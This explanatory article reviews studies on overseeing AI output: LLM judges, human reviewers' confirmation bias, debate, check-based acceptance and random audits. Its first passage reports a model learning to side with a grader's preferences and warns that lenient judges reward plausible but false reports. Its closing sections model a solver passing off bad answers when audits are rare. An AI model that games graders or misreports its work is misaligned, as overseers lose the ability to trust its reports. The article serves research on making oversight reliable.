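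Another of the researchers' results counts against the possibility that the gap widens only because later checkpoints absorb such documents better. On 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training. The model's behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either group against a fictional European law.

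The findings cover one run and a narrow set of tasks, and safety training might have changed them. The graders in the documents had stated preferences, so the study did not test whether models discover preferences that a grader leaves unstated. If they do, a judge that passes plausible reports without opening the files encourages the model to write plausible reports.

### Revising on the advice of a judge that cannot see the task

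Feedback can also do harm when it isn't used for training. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after reading a judge's report. The tasks came from IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. The blind judge saw the response but not the instruction. The program scored every revision, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The researchers also ran the procedure on short factual questions and arithmetic problems.

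| After one round of revision | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only the word "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| True list of defects | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, the blind judge's reports were worse than no report. With them, the model repaired 90 requirements and broke 331, whereas it repaired 98 and broke 56 when the researchers simply told it to revise. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 through edits aimed at something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds.

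Here the judge was too critical rather than too lenient. It had to guess what the response should have looked like, and the model changed correct work to fit that guess, even though it still had the real instruction.

A judge that cannot see the instruction at all is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request without the specific requirements, as would happen if they were in a system prompt the judge never received. Its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points.

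The factual questions are closer to ordinary use, since the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the source. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73% after revision with the judge's reports and to 74% after a request to revise without a report, so the reports did little or no harm beyond that caused by revising itself. On arithmetic, the request alone gave the worst results. Kumar and colleagues suggest an explanation they did not test. A model can reread an instruction to check its work, but it has nothing more to consult about a finished calculation, so they think a request for changes leads it to alter correct solutions.

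Judges that saw the task did not always give useful advice. The informed judge in the table, a Gemini model, made arithmetic slightly worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead, informed reports raised scores on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points, while blind reports lowered all three. Acting on only the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage on the instructions by about 60%.

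### People who already know the model's answer

Human overseers also have priors, and a reliable model gives them a strong prior that its answers are correct. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right, then tested whether they could find its mistakes.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned the model, and answered again. The model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

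Half of them also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, a form of "consider the opposite". This group scored 73% and the other 69%, and the planned analysis found no significant benefit. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point difference on those would appear as 4 points overall.

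That comparison rests on one question per participant and needs a replication designed to test it. The conversations give some idea of what helped participants overcome a wrong model answer, which they did 72 times out of 192. In 40 of these cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together useful information from several questions. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer. A more consistent model would give participants fewer of these clues.

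The second study let people look for outside evidence. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

Participants' research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Someone who knew how likely each finding was and updated by Bayes' rule would, on average, lose confidence in a false answer as evidence came in. So either the participants misread what they found, or the sources they could find were misleading on these questions. Recchia and colleagues favor the first explanation and suggest that people credited the model's conclusion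 whenever they confirmed any of its supporting claims.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored little better than chance. The group was too small for a firm comparison, but seeing the model's answer gave the main group no clear advantage over searching the web.

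### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate produces better labels for training. A proposer model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge had all the evidence in both conditions because it could always see the problem and the solution.

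The table gives the gain from debate in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns are based on a review of the judges' written reasoning and show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
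|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, though the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three, it mainly made judges less likely to endorse wrong solutions, the error that does the most damage in training, and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones.

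In the two pairings without a clear gain, the judge checked less after a critic gave its opinion. The judge summarized that opinion as testimony, though it was no more reliable than the judge's own. The researchers conclude that debate needs a critic who is better than the judge at spotting errors and a judge who verifies what the critic says. Both requirements went unmet in the same two pairings, so the study cannot show whether meeting only one would be enough.

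In the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so further argument added almost nothing. On the code problems, adding a second independent advocate for the solution did not close the gap to debate. The critic was useful because it named something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. The study did not address whether a model trained on these labels would improve.

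### Making acceptance depend on a check

An overseer who is given more arguments can still decide from a prior. A stricter design accepts a claim only if it passes checks whose results the overseen model cannot influence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what such checks can guarantee.

In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with the fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, the check exposes this with a probability of at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. A schedule with one fault survives k such checks with probability

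(1 − 1/J)^k

If one of 20 requirements is broken and random checks can repeat, it takes 59 checks to bring the probability of missing it below 5%, so it would be easier to go through all 20. Random checks are more efficient when faults are common. If 5 of the 20 were broken, 11 checks would be enough to find at least one with the same confidence.

Every check is also another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake. An organizer who misreads the records once in 100 checks would approve a faultless schedule only 55% of the time after 59 checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive a range of acceptable review lengths, which depends on the reviewer's skill, effort and fatigue. They have not measured these in people, and many tasks cannot be split into requirements that someone can check one at a time.

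### Random audits and their cost

When nobody can check every verdict, people can regrade a random sample. A random sample can catch errors even when they come from a prior that all the judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) includes simulations in which all the judges failed together on about 8% of items. With human audits of 5% to 15% of the items, the statistical guarantees still held. The judges' quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

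*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the cost of estimating a rate θ from random human labels alone, with a standard error of τ and a price of c per label:

cost = c × θ(1 − θ) / τ²

A developer needs 900 human labels to measure a 10% error rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, which takes 75 hours at five minutes per label. A standard error of 2 points takes 225 labels and about 19 hours. Combining a judge's verdicts with a smaller human sample can be cheaper, but only if the judge is informative enough. When judge calls cost almost nothing, each human label used to calibrate the judge must leave less uncertainty than a label used for direct auditing.

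*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analyzing brain scans, includes a typical audit. The researchers drew a random 20% of the automated verdicts, 272 in all, and confirmed 261. The other 11 disagreements were of degree, and none reversed a verdict on whether the evidence supported a claim. A sample of this size puts the true rate of disagreement between about 2% and 7%. But the researchers checked each item against its recorded verdict, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that people are more inclined to accept a model's answer when they know it. Auditors could avoid this by grading each item before seeing the verdict.

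Auditors must check many verdicts to find a rare error. If an error affects a fraction f of verdicts, an auditor needs about 3/f samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. That is about 300 samples for an error in 1% of verdicts and 3,000 for one in 0.1%.

Sending people the verdicts that look most doubtful saves review time. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a weak safety judge's confidence to decide which responses people review, and aims to keep the share of unsafe responses that escape review below a chosen limit. Two versions of the method slightly exceeded the limit on one of two test sets, which includes attacks designed to fool automated judges. Graders that judge from priors are often confident when they are wrong, so a developer who reviews doubtful verdicts should also review a random sample of the confident ones.

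Audits can also deter a model from producing bad work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that gains g by passing off a bad answer and loses d if an audit catches it, where d is the difference between the reward for an approved answer and the penalty for a rejected one. Honest work is the better strategy for the solver when the probability of an audit exceeds g/d. If the loss is ten times the gain, auditing just over one answer in ten is enough, and a larger penalty lowers the required rate further.

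An auditor trained on rewards may stop auditing. If it earns 10 points for each bad answer it catches and loses 1 point per audit, auditing lowers its score on average once more than 90% of the answers are sound. The solver can then cheat again, and the two never settle into a stable pattern. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards throughout training to address this, which reduced a small programming model's false claims of correct code by up to 52%. A developer could also set a fixed audit rate that does not depend on the auditor's rewards.

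This calculation assumes that an audit always reaches the right verdict. If the auditor makes mistakes, the required audit rate becomes g/(J × d), where J is Youden's J for the auditor. With a J of 0.7, the required rate in the example rises from 10% to about 14%. An auditor that passes everything has a J of 0, so no audit rate is high enough.
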